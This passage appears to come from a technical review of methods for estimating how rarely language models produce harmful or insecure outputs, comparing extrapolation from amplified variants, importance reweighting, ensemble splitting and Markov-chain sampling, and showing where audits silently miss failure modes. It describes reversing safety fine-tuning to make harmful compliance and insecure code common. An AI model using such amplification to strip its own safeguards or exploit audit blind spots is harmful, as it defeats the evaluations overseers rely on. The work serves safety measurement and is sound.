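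Real answers contain many tokens, and the argument doesn't carry over to them automatically. Reichherzer and colleagues stress that straight lines for individual tokens do not in general produce a straight line for the failure rate of complete outputs, and that the trend is something they observed. In the appendix to their paper they derive how much it bends at any point on the path:

curvature = (variance of the failures' scores) − (average token variance)

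An output's *score* is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes along the path. The first term bends the curve upwards and is large when some failures become common much faster than others. The second term bends the curve downwards. It measures how widely the two models' disagreement varies across the possible next tokens, summed over the tokens of a failing output. In the "Sure" or "Sorry" case, the first term is zero and the second is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the compliance rate, so the second term is tiny while compliance is rare and largest at 50%.

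The kind of failure can also change as the mix of two models changes. Liu, Guo and colleagues mixed a safety-trained Zephyr 7B model with its earlier version and asked how to make a fake credit card. The earlier version listed the steps, and the safety-trained one advised strongly against it. When the safety-trained model made up one sixth of the mix, the answer began by refusing to condone crime and then gave a general overview. This is only an illustration, with one answer at each setting, but a line fitted across such mixtures would combine blunt compliance with compliance after a warning.

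### Underestimates from mixed failure modes

Suppose that each failure mode follows a straight line on a log scale, so that its rate at a distance s from the target is A · e^(ks), where the starting rate A and growth rate k differ between modes. The slope of the logarithm of the total rate is then the average of the growth rates, weighted by each mode's share of the failures at that distance. Fast-growing modes have a larger share closer to the variant, so the curve gets steeper in that direction, which makes it convex. A tangent taken near the variant is therefore too steep for the rest of the path and underestimates the rate at the target. So does a line fitted to several points on the curve, apart from sampling noise.

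A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's write-up gave a simple example in the comments. In this example, the target calls the user a "numbskull" once in 1,000,000 outputs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The variant often produces "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", and mixing in more of the variant doesn't make "buffoon" more common. The table shows the rates along the path from target to variant, assuming that "numbskull" appears in 10% of the variant's outputs.

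| Position on the path (α) | "Numbskull" | "Buffoon" | Either insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (variant) | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| 0.2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| 0.4 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.6 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.8 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (target) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

With 100 rollouts per setting, a researcher would see failures only near the top of the table, where nearly all of them are "numbskull". A line fits these points almost perfectly and predicts a rate of 10⁻⁶ for the target, but the true rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 11 times too low. In the earlier two-mode example, extrapolation would similarly follow mode A and give an estimate five times too low, as reweighting does in a typical run.

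Reichherzer and colleagues found a comparable error in real code. The task was to write a function that converts a file from one format to another, and the fine-tuning they reversed had taught the model only to load the file safely. All eight failures in 100,000 direct rollouts from one checkpoint did load the file safely but mishandled an error. The extrapolated rate was about eight times too low. Yet for a slightly earlier checkpoint, whose failures were of the same kind, the estimate was only 14% below the direct count. A mismatch between the failures is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't always ruin the estimate. (Both direct counts are small, at eight and five failures.)

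The commenter proposed limiting how much the variant can change each token's probability. With a cap of 1,000 on the ratio between the mixture and the target, the probability of "numbskull" could rise to at most one in 1,000 and that of "buffoon" to at most one in 100. A variant trained to produce as many insults as possible would then have to use both, in the target's own proportions. Without a cap, it could raise the score of "numbskull" until every other word had almost no probability. Like the token-by-token mixing described earlier, the cap gives a much weaker guarantee over long outputs.

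Before the insult example, Pernice and Aranguri had replied to a comment about the cap. They liked the idea but thought it fit importance sampling better, as a way of choosing the proposal. The commenter thought it might also help extrapolation, but was unsure whether the trend would stay straight. In the write-up, the researchers name two limits. The method requires another model that fails more often, and the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

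### Overestimates from saturation

A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten as it approaches the variant. A line fitted to the flat part falls too slowly when extended back to the target, so it overestimates the target's failure rate.

The "Sure" or "Sorry" case shows how quickly this error grows. Suppose the odds of complying are 1 to 100,000 at the target and 100 to 1 at the variant. The table gives the estimates from tangents at different points on the path, assuming the researcher knows the exact rate and slope at each point.

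| Compliance rate where the researcher measures | Estimate relative to the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 2.3 times |
| 30% | 17 times |
| 50% | 158 times |

Fitting several settings at once reduces the error but doesn't remove it. A line fitted to the six settings from α = 0.55 to α = 0.30, where the compliance rate rises from 1.4% to 44%, would give an estimate 2.8 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri's cut-off of 50% therefore includes some settings where the log rate no longer follows a straight line. In this idealised case, fitting the log odds instead of the log rate would remove the error, but longer answers may not follow such a simple curve.

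The stopping rule also biases the extrapolated estimate upward. If the true rate at a setting is 0.3%, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 26% chance of containing a failure. When it does, the measured rate is at least 1%, which raises the fitted line at the end nearest the target. When it doesn't, the setting is left out of the fit, so no low measurement offsets the overestimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw much larger errors from saturation. In one coding task, 68% of rollouts failed at the setting where they measured, and extrapolating from there gave rates for the two checkpoints that were 10.8 and 71 times the direct counts. After seeing this kind of case, they added a rule against giving an estimate when more than half of the batch fails. In a separate test with 35 failure rates, they moved the measurement one unit of α closer to saturation, and only six estimates were within a factor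 of three of the direct counts. Moving it two units the other way gave 31 estimates, of which 29 were within that range.

Saturation and mixed failure modes can occur on the same path, and the errors they cause then partly cancel. An estimate for one request may be accurate partly because of this cancellation, so its accuracy is weak evidence that extrapolation will work for another request.

### Checking the unmeasured part of the path

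Engineers have long relied on similar extrapolations. They run components at high temperature or voltage to make them fail within weeks, then estimate how long the components would last in normal use. According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007), such a test has to produce the same failure mode as normal use, and estimates can be seriously wrong if several modes speed up at different rates. In a study of light-emitting diodes, a new failure mode appeared at the highest temperature and current, and including those results led to physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

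The shape of the curve matters even with a single failure mode. The review compares two ways of relating load to life for a set of metal springs. One predicted that 10% of the springs would fail within 900 million cycles, and the other within 84 million. The first fitted the data better, but the data alone could not rule out the second. The review also cites the engineer Evans, who thought speeding up failures tenfold was reasonable and much larger factors tended to be "figments of the imagination". Raising the failure rate from one in 100,000 rollouts to one in ten speeds up failures by a factor of 10,000.

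Reichherzer and colleagues give a limit on the extrapolation error that grows with the distance to the target. The error in the logarithm of the estimate is at most the sum of three terms: the error in the measured log rate, the slope error times the distance, and half the maximum curvature times the distance squared. Halving the distance therefore halves the second term and quarters the third. But calculating the limit requires the maximum curvature over the whole path, which can't be determined from rollouts at the measured settings.

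Measuring closer to the target may not reveal the bend either. In the insult example, the true rate at α = 0.8 is only twice what the line predicts, so 300,000 rollouts there would produce about six failures instead of the predicted three. The same number of rollouts from the target would produce about 3.3 failures instead of the predicted 0.3. A researcher who can run that many rollouts for a few requests would learn more by sampling the target directly.

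## Reweighting and extrapolation compared on insecure code

Reweighting and extrapolation rest on different assumptions, so applying both to the same rollouts can show where each goes wrong. Reichherzer and colleagues did this with code-writing models whose failures they could also count directly. Their method, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE), uses a single batch of judged rollouts from an amplified model to estimate the failure rate both ways.

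Their running example is a short function that checks whether a user's secret token matches the expected one. The obvious code, `supplied == expected`, can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who times the replies may learn how much of a guess is right. Python's `hmac.compare_digest` is designed to take the same time wherever the difference lies. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, to use the secure function. The judge is a small program that parses the code and counts any plain comparison of the two tokens as a failure.

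### Reversing the fine-tuning

At each token, the software combines the log probabilities of the model before fine-tuning (the base) and after it:

amplified = base + α · (base − fine-tuned)

It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and −1 gives the fine-tuned one. A positive α moves away from the base model in the direction opposite to the training, which makes the insecure code common. This is logit diff amplification with the two checkpoints swapped. Both the base and fine-tuned models are targets here, because a developer wants to know how often the model failed before and after the training.

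When the researchers compared six fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, the failure rate climbed much faster with α in some than in others, and longer training made it climb faster. They therefore needed a way to find a useful α for each copy without judging a batch at every candidate value, which would use up the labels the method is meant to save.

### Choosing a setting without labels

ALE instead measures how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the base model's, using the KL divergence D(α). This requires only rollouts and token probabilities. The divergence splits into three parts:

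D(α) = d(P(α)‖P(0)) + P(α) · K_fail + (1 − P(α)) · K_ok

P(α) is the failure rate, and d is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with the given probabilities. K_fail measures how much the mix of failures has changed, and K_ok does the same for acceptable outputs. If K_ok is small and K_fail is roughly constant, D depends almost entirely on the failure rate, rising as failures become common and leveling off once nearly every output fails.

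The software uses the height of this plateau to convert D into an approximate failure rate without a judge. For example, if D levels off at 9.2 nats, a setting where D is 0.6 nats has a failure rate of about 10%. The software then looks for three consecutive intervals where the log of the approximate failure rate rises almost linearly, and picks the upper end of the highest such stretch as the *anchor*. If no stretch is straight enough, it relaxes the rule, and as a last resort it takes the largest α with an approximate failure rate of at most 30%.

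The plateau includes K_fail, so it does not directly give the base model's failure rate. Ignoring K_fail gives a rate of e^−9.2, or about one in 10,000, which would be 7.4 times too low if K_fail were 2 nats. Harmless changes in wording can also distort the scan, especially in longer outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the scan only to choose the anchor, so a distorted scan leads them to choose a poor one but does not enter the estimate.

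### Getting the slope from the failures

The researchers then draw 1,024 fresh rollouts at the anchor and judge them. The share that fail gives the height of the curve at that point. The researchers can calculate the slope from the token probabilities of those failures, whereas fitting a line, as Pernice and Aranguri do, would require batches at several settings.

For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log probability under the base minus its log probability under the fine-tuned model. The *score* of an output x, which is the rate at which ln p_α(x) changes along the path, can then be calculated as

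G(x) = Σₜ [d(xₜ) − average of d over the amplified model's possible next tokens]

The average appears because raising some tokens' probabilities must lower others'. The failure rate is P(α) = Σ p_α(x) · h(x), where h(x) is 1 for a failure, and differentiating it gives

dP/dα = Σ p_α(x) · G(x) · h(x)

Dividing both sides by P(α) turns p_α(x) · h(x) into the probability of x among failures. The left-hand side becomes the slope of ln P, so

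slope of the log failure rate = average score of the failures

If a fraction r of the batch fails with average score s, the extrapolated rate at distance Δ from the anchor is r · e^(−Δs).

Suppose a single token determines whether the model writes the insecure comparison. The base model writes it once in 10,000 rollouts and the fine-tuned model once in 100,000. At α = 2, the rate is about 1%, so 1,024 rollouts would contain about ten failures, each with a score of 2.28. Using that score to go back two units gives an estimated rate of 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ for the base model, and going back three gives 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ for the fine-tuned model. Both estimates are within 6% of the true rates.

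Statisticians have long used the same identity to compare quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude. In *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions*, Yao, Cademartori and colleagues (2020) compare extrapolation from one slope with importance sampling and conclude that neither is better in general. They warn that both can "fail silently". Their method measures the slope all along the path and adds up the changes, so it does not have to assume a straight line. That would be hard here because the slope comes from observed failures, and there are almost none near the target.

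Reweighting the 1,024 rollouts also gives an estimate without extra sampling, with the amplified model at the anchor as the proposal distribution. ALE reports the extrapolated estimate and uses the reweighted one as a cross-check.

### Accuracy on 41 failure rates

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 29 failure rates for short expressions like the token comparison and 12 for complete function bodies. They compared each estimate with a direct count of at least five failures. Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, including some for rates of a few in 100,000.

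They also ran a competing approach that chooses its setting with the cross-entropy method, as Angell and colleagues do. They judged 128 pilot rollouts at each candidate setting, then reweighted 1,024 rollouts from the best one. The table lists this approach as tuned reweighting.

| | Typical error | Bias | Spread | Judged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short expressions** | | | | |
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
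| Reweighting, same batch | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 14,300 |
| Tuned reweighting | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| **Function bodies** | | | | |
| Extrapolation | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| Reweighting, same batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| Tuned reweighting | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate misses in either direction. Bias is the geometric mean of the ratios of estimate to count, so a value below 1 means the estimates tend to be too low. Spread is the factor by which those ratios typically scatter. The ideal value for all three measures is 1.

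On short expressions, all three methods work well and tuned reweighting is the most accurate. Extrapolation needs a quarter of the labels but reduces computation much less. Including the unlabelled scan, ALE generated 50,200 rollouts for the short expressions, compared with 56,100 for tuned reweighting. The method is therefore most useful when judging an output takes much more work than generating it, which is hardly true of an automatic check of one line of code.

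The two kinds of estimate also work best at different settings. Extrapolating from the settings chosen for tuned reweighting gave a typical error of 134, because a setting that produces many failures may lie where the curve has flattened. Beh and Morio (2026) find a similar conflict in theory in *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once*. The best proposal for estimating a probability alone keeps all failures in their original proportions. When the probability's sensitivity to a parameter must be estimated too, the best proposal gives extra weight to failures with large positive or negative scores.

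On function bodies, the typical errors are almost the same, but the spread of same-batch reweighting rises to 6.25, so a few of its estimates must be very far off. Its bias is only 0.78 because some large underestimates and overestimates partly cancel.

### How coverage affects the two estimates

The function bodies come from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether generated code is both correct and secure. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), it has 119 tasks covering 31 types of weakness in five programming languages. Its security test runs the program on an input crafted to exploit the weakness, so code doesn't fail just for resembling a vulnerable pattern. Reichherzer and colleagues counted code as a failure when it worked correctly but failed the security test. They picked Python tasks by hand, favouring those with several forms of failure.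 Because the original model failed too often on these tasks, they used an earlier and a later checkpoint of a secure fine-tune as the two ends of the path.

They measured *coverage* as the share of a checkpoint's directly sampled failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. Two programs counted as the same if they differed only in indentation or blank lines. In the next table, each estimate is a multiple of the direct rate, so 1 is a perfect match.

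| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate (failures) | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Tuned reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (21) | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ (5) | 0.00 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ (8) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Signed login tokens, later | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (23) | 0.61 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
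| Signed login tokens, earlier | 1.4 × 10⁻² (72) | 0.82 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Encryption, earlier | 3.9 × 10⁻³ (20) | 0.90 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, later | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ (18) | 0.94 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| File conversion, step 6 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ (25) | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| Search patterns, later | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ (29) | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Search patterns, earlier | 2.9 × 10⁻² (148) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
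| Key size, earlier | 7.2 × 10⁻³ (37) | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| File conversion, second run | 8.1 × 10⁻³ (83) | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In each of the seven rows with coverage of at least 0.90, one of the reweighted estimates is the closest, and extrapolation is too high. In the five rows with lower coverage, extrapolation is the closest. Reweighting performs badly in the top three rows, as the theory of missed failure modes predicts.

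The good results also come disproportionately from failures that are not very rare. Four of the rates are above 0.7%, so 1,024 direct rollouts would have produced at least seven failures each on average, enough to measure these rates without an altered copy. Only five rates are below 2 in 10,000, and three of those have almost no coverage.

Poor coverage may be a particular risk when the variant comes from reversing a fine-tune. Training removes some kinds of failure more thoroughly than others, and the failures that remain are likely to be the kinds it hardly affected. Reversing the training therefore does little to make them more common. This doesn't always happen, as coverage stays above 0.9 for the later checkpoints of the key-size and search-pattern tasks.

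In the file-conversion task from the previous section, the failures at steps 8 and 9 came from a mishandled error rather than unsafe loading. The direct rate barely changed between these steps, while the extrapolated rate fell from about 9 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The extrapolation was probably tracking unsafe loading, which the training was removing. If unsafe loading had still occurred 9 times in 100,000 at step 8, the 50,000 direct rollouts should have contained about four cases, but they contained none. The close match at step 8 therefore seems to be a coincidence, since the two rates were for different failures.

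Same-batch reweighting was 11 times too high at step 8 for a different reason. The batch happened to include one failure that amplification hadn't made common, and this failure accounted for most of the estimate. Its weight must have been around 1, meaning the fine-tuned model was about as likely to write it as the amplified one. If such failures occur once in 10,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing one in 1,024 rollouts is only about 10%. Without that failure, the estimate would have been well below the direct rate. Coverage is still zero because the program did not exactly match any of the five direct failures, so the measure can miss failures of the same kind that are written differently.

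### One batch, two opposite results

On the encryption task, the estimates for both checkpoints came from the same 1,024 rollouts. For the later checkpoint, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. For the earlier one, reweighting was only 32% too high, while extrapolation was five times too high.

The paper's numbers show how this happened. The anchor was at α = 0.57, where 309 rollouts (30%) failed. The table compares the true fall in the failure rate with the fall along the extrapolated line.

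| Part of the path | True fall | Fall along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor to earlier checkpoint | 77-fold | 15-fold |
| Earlier to later checkpoint | 33-fold | 125-fold |

The line is much too shallow over the first part, as expected if the curve flattens near the anchor. It is much too steep over the second part, as happens when a failure that amplification doesn't affect starts to dominate. The two errors largely cancel by the later checkpoint, so the 1.31 in the first row is partly luck. This weakens the paper's conclusion that extrapolation works better than reweighting when coverage is poor. Of the three rows with almost no coverage, one estimate was too low by a factor of eight, and the other two seem to be accurate by coincidence.

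On this task, the scan found no straight stretch under either the strict or the relaxed rule, so the software fell back on the 30% limit. That was a warning sign, but the same thing happened on the login-token task, where extrapolation was accurate for both checkpoints.

### Why the intervals leave out missing failures

The researchers gave each ratio a 95% interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples of the same size from the observed rollouts, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate each time. This shows how much the estimate depends on which rollouts were sampled. Reichherzer and colleagues note that the interval can't account for a failure mode absent from the observed rollouts, because no resample would contain it.

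For the later encryption checkpoint, the reweighted estimate is 0.013, with an interval from 0.0082 to 0.02. The upper end of this narrow interval is 50 times too low. At step 8 of the file-conversion task, where the batch did contain the rare failure, the interval runs from 0.19 to 52. About 37% of resamples leave out the rollout with that failure, so the recalculated estimates are very low without it and very high with it. The interval is therefore narrow when the batch misses the important failure and wide when it contains it, the same reversal as with effective sample size.

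Intervals for importance sampling can be too narrow even without distinct failure modes. In a test with normal distributions, *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) found that two standard methods gave severely overconfident intervals when the weights had a heavy tail.

The intervals for extrapolation are unreliable for a separate reason. Resampling captures the noise in the failure count and the average score but not the error from the bend in the path. Seven of the 12 intervals for extrapolation include the direct rate, compared with ten of the 12 for same-batch reweighting. But when the interval misses the direct rate, most of the extrapolated estimates are off by less than a factor of two, whereas the two reweighted estimates are 24 and 77 times too low.

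### What an auditor can learn from disagreement

An auditor can't calculate coverage, because that requires the target's own failures. In the table, finding them took up to 200,000 direct rollouts for one checkpoint. What the auditor does have is two estimates from the same batch. In an appendix, Reichherzer and colleagues show exactly what the gap between them contains:

ln(reweighted / extrapolated) = effect of the bend + error in the average weight + Δ · (error in the slope)

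The first term is negative if the path bends downwards, as it does near saturation, which makes the extrapolated estimate higher. The second is strongly negative if the batch lacks the failures with large weights. The third reflects noise in the average score. Both estimates use the same share of rollouts that failed, so it cancels out, and an error in it, including one caused by a faulty judge, can't produce a gap.

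A large gap between the extrapolation and same-batch reweighting estimates is a useful warning that at least one of them is inaccurate. In the table, the two differ by more than a factor of three in four rows, and in each of these at least one is off by more than a factor of three. In seven of the remaining eight rows, both are within a factor of two of the direct rate.

The exception is step 9 of the file-conversion task. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.9, but they are too low by factors of 8 and 24. Tuned reweighting is also too low, by a factor of 18. All three estimates miss the same failures because they all come from amplifying in the same direction. A cut-off of 2.5 would have caught this case, but there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that any check that itself depends on an importance sampling estimate will be ineffective, and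 comparing the two estimates is such a check.

Disagreement between the estimates also doesn't show which one to believe. If reweighting gives the higher estimate, the auditor can check the weights and will often find that one or two failures account for most of it. If extrapolation gives the higher estimate, either the path bends or the batch is missing a failure mode. The encryption task had both problems in the same batch, and extrapolation was higher for both checkpoints.

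A cautious auditor could report the higher of the two estimates, since overestimating is usually safer than underestimating. In this table, the higher estimate would have been too low only at step 9 of the file-conversion task, and about 5 to 11 times too high in three other rows.

ALE reports an extrapolated estimate only if there are at least two failures and the slope is positive. Under the rule described in the previous section, it withholds both the reweighted and extrapolated estimates when most of a batch fails. Yet in the saturated task that prompted that rule, the reweighted estimates were within 6% of the direct counts for both checkpoints. In such cases, an auditor with some reason to think coverage is good would do better to keep the reweighted estimate than to discard both.

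None of these rules detects missing failures, and reweighting can lose them abruptly. In a separate test on 35 rates for short expressions, every reweighted estimate was within a factor of three when the researchers sampled at the anchor or two units beyond it. Three units beyond it, the typical error was still 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. One output had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and it no longer appeared in the batch. Repeating the measurement at a few settings would have exposed this problem because the estimate changed suddenly, but it wouldn't help with a failure that is equally rare at every setting.

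### How far the results apply

All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and a fixed prompt for each case. The short expressions had a limit of 48 tokens, and the file-conversion programs had a median length of 50 tokens. Longer outputs would make the weights more uneven and give the scan more harmless variation to pick up. The fine-tuning used the same function-body tasks, so it directly affected the failures being measured. A general round of safety training might not provide such a clear direction to reverse.

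The failures are narrower than the word "insecure" suggests. For example, the 13 direct failures at steps 8 and 9 of the file-conversion task did not demonstrate an exploitable weakness.

The comparison also excludes the rarest cases, because a rate needed at least five directly counted failures to be among the 41. The researchers note that their results describe these measurable rates rather than every case they attempted. The variants also all lie on the path between two checkpoints. Angell and colleagues steer copies, mix them with the target and switch from them back to the target. Those copies might cover failures that this path misses, but Reichherzer and colleagues borrowed only the way Angell and colleagues choose a setting.

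## Estimates made without an altered copy

The estimates in the last four sections came from a variant's failures, so they missed any failure the variant never produced. Other methods take every token from the target itself and change only which of its outputs they pursue. These methods can also miss failures, but for different reasons, so they could be used to check a variant.

### Splitting and pruning partial outputs

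Huber and Kim introduced *weighted ensemble sampling* in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. The target starts N outputs to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. After every few tokens, the software sorts the partial outputs into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure. It draws about the same number of partial outputs from each bin, in proportion to their weights, which copies some and drops others. It then divides each bin's total weight equally among the outputs drawn from it, and the target continues writing them. Once all the outputs are complete, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures.

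Suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial outputs look like refusals and ten look like the start of compliance. After the pause, each bin holds 500 outputs. Each apparent refusal has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and each apparent compliance has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of the 500 apparent compliances end in failure, they add 0.001 to the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased however the software sorts the outputs, but its precision depends heavily on the sorting. A judge's score for the text so far is uninformative when the text is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues first group outputs with similar internal activations and sort by the score later. They tested this on the small story-writing model described earlier, which produces toxic text about once in 80,000 rollouts. The table shows results from 40 repetitions with 14,336 rollouts each.

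| How the software sorted partial outputs | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then score (best version listed) | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Activations, then score (another version) | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

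The best version roughly halved the number of rollouts needed, and poor sorting was worse than no sorting. Liu and colleagues tried many versions, so the best figure probably overstates the savings somewhat.

Effective sample size is misleading here too. In the best version, 77% of the final outputs were toxic and the effective sample size was about 750. With that many independent failures, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 4% of the true rate. Their actual standard deviation was 160% of the true rate, probably because many of the final outputs grew from copies of the same few openings.

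On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates for the three types of harmful request differed from the direct rates by 14%, 16% and 26%, less than half the steered copy's errors. But individual estimates varied by about 20%, 20% and 27% of the direct rate, which is less variation than counting failures in the same number of rollouts would give only for the rarest type. The evidence comes from only five repetitions.

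Weighted ensemble sampling works badly when an output that will end in failure looks harmless until late. In the two-mode example, a warning followed by compliance may resemble a refusal for most of the answer. If the software puts mode B outputs in the same bin as the refusals, that bin gets 500 of the 1,000 places, and there is a 96% chance that none of them becomes a mode B failure, about the same as with the even mixture of target and variant. A single failure could also cause a similar overestimate, because with two equally filled bins no output can have more than twice its weight under direct sampling.

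Yang and colleagues tried a related method on much rarer events. The method copied partial outputs that looked promising after a two-token look-ahead and dropped others. For ten words with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because most of the surviving outputs came from a few openings.

One advantage of weighted ensemble sampling over variants is that researchers can reuse its rollouts if they later widen the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxic text, the true rate for one prompt rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the steered copy's existing rollouts were 3% off under the old definition and 58% too low under the new one. Under the new definition, estimates from the versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations were within about 2% of the true rate.

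### Editing outputs and accepting or rejecting the edits

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete output and repeatedly edit it. The software cuts the output at a random point and has the target write a new ending. If the new version has a higher score for the behaviour of interest, the software keeps it. If the score is lower by d, the software keeps the new version with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias, and otherwise returns to the old one. With outputs of fixed length, this *Markov chain* eventually produces each output x with probability

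p_b(x) = p(x) · e^(b·s(x)) / Z(b)

Here s(x) is the score and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs with the same score keep their original proportions, so a chain that runs for long enough produces equally scored failures in those proportions.

The researchers run chains at several bias strengths and combine the samples. If a share αⱼ of the samples comes from strength bⱼ, the weight of an output is

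w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ · e^(bⱼ·s(x)) / Z(bⱼ)]

The target's probability cancels out, so the method needs only the text of the outputs. The software can estimate the unknown constants Z(bⱼ) from the same samples.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on a story-writing model with eight million parameters, using 100-token continuations of one opening. They estimated how often the text would be unusually hard to read, unusually probable or unusually improbable. Each analysis used more than 400 million tokens, about as many as 4.2 million direct rollouts. The chains reached results far rarer than any in the direct rollouts. They also produced examples of a failure that few people would have predicted, in which the model repeats a syllable dozens of times and still gives the text a high probability.

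The estimates of the lowest rates are only rough. Doubling the chain length changed some of them by almost their full value, and there were too few direct rollouts to check them. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the method on single words whose rates they could measure accurately. They gave the method 1.38 times the computing time of their own fine-tuned variant, counting the time spent training the variant.

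| Word | True rate | Markov chain estimate | Fine-tuned variant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains never produced any of the three words with rates below about 10⁻⁵. Even for "atten", they raised the frequency only about sixfold. Yang and colleagues used the same ten bias strengths for every word, so stronger biases might have worked better. The table also gives only one estimate per word. The cut-off near 10⁻⁵ therefore applies to this setup rather than to the method in general. The failure can be hard to notice because the standard convergence check compares the chains with each other, and chains that all miss the event can agree perfectly.

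Like training a fine-tuned variant, the method needs a score that rises gradually as an output gets closer to failure, not just a yes-or-no judgment.

### Rates over random prompts

All of these methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the target's random outputs fail. Other researchers keep the output deterministic and vary the prompt. If D(c) is the probability of drawing prompt c and g(c) is the model's greedy answer to it, they estimate

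Σ D(c) · h(g(c))

Suppose a model complies with each harmful request in one of every 10,000 rollouts and refuses in the rest. Its greedy answers are all refusals, so its failure rate over prompts is zero, but its rate at each prompt is 10⁻⁴. Another model might always comply with one request in 10,000 and never with the others. Its failure rate over prompts is 10⁻⁴, but its rate at any single prompt is either zero or one. The two kinds of rate can therefore differ even when both are correct.

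In 2024, Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center ran an early experiment on estimating how often a model behaves a certain way across prompts, described in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. They tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The true rates were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

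Importance sampling over the inputs worked best. The main alternative fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail, without needing to find an input that produced the token. ARC gives an example where only this kind of approach could work. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the hash as random.

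*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to commercial models. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. It draws a random vector and converts it into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a small surrogate model, Qwen3-0.6B. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the target and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts to find 900 more whose replies meet this length cut-off, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off. Each completed step multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

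The method took three such steps to reach replies of 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. In the last batch, 33.5% of replies were that long, which gives a rate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 1.31 × 10⁻² from 1,900 queries. Sending GPT-5.4 1,900 random prompts would have produced about 25 replies of that length, so the method had only a small advantage for that model. Both models used random sampling, so these rates average over outputs as well as prompts.

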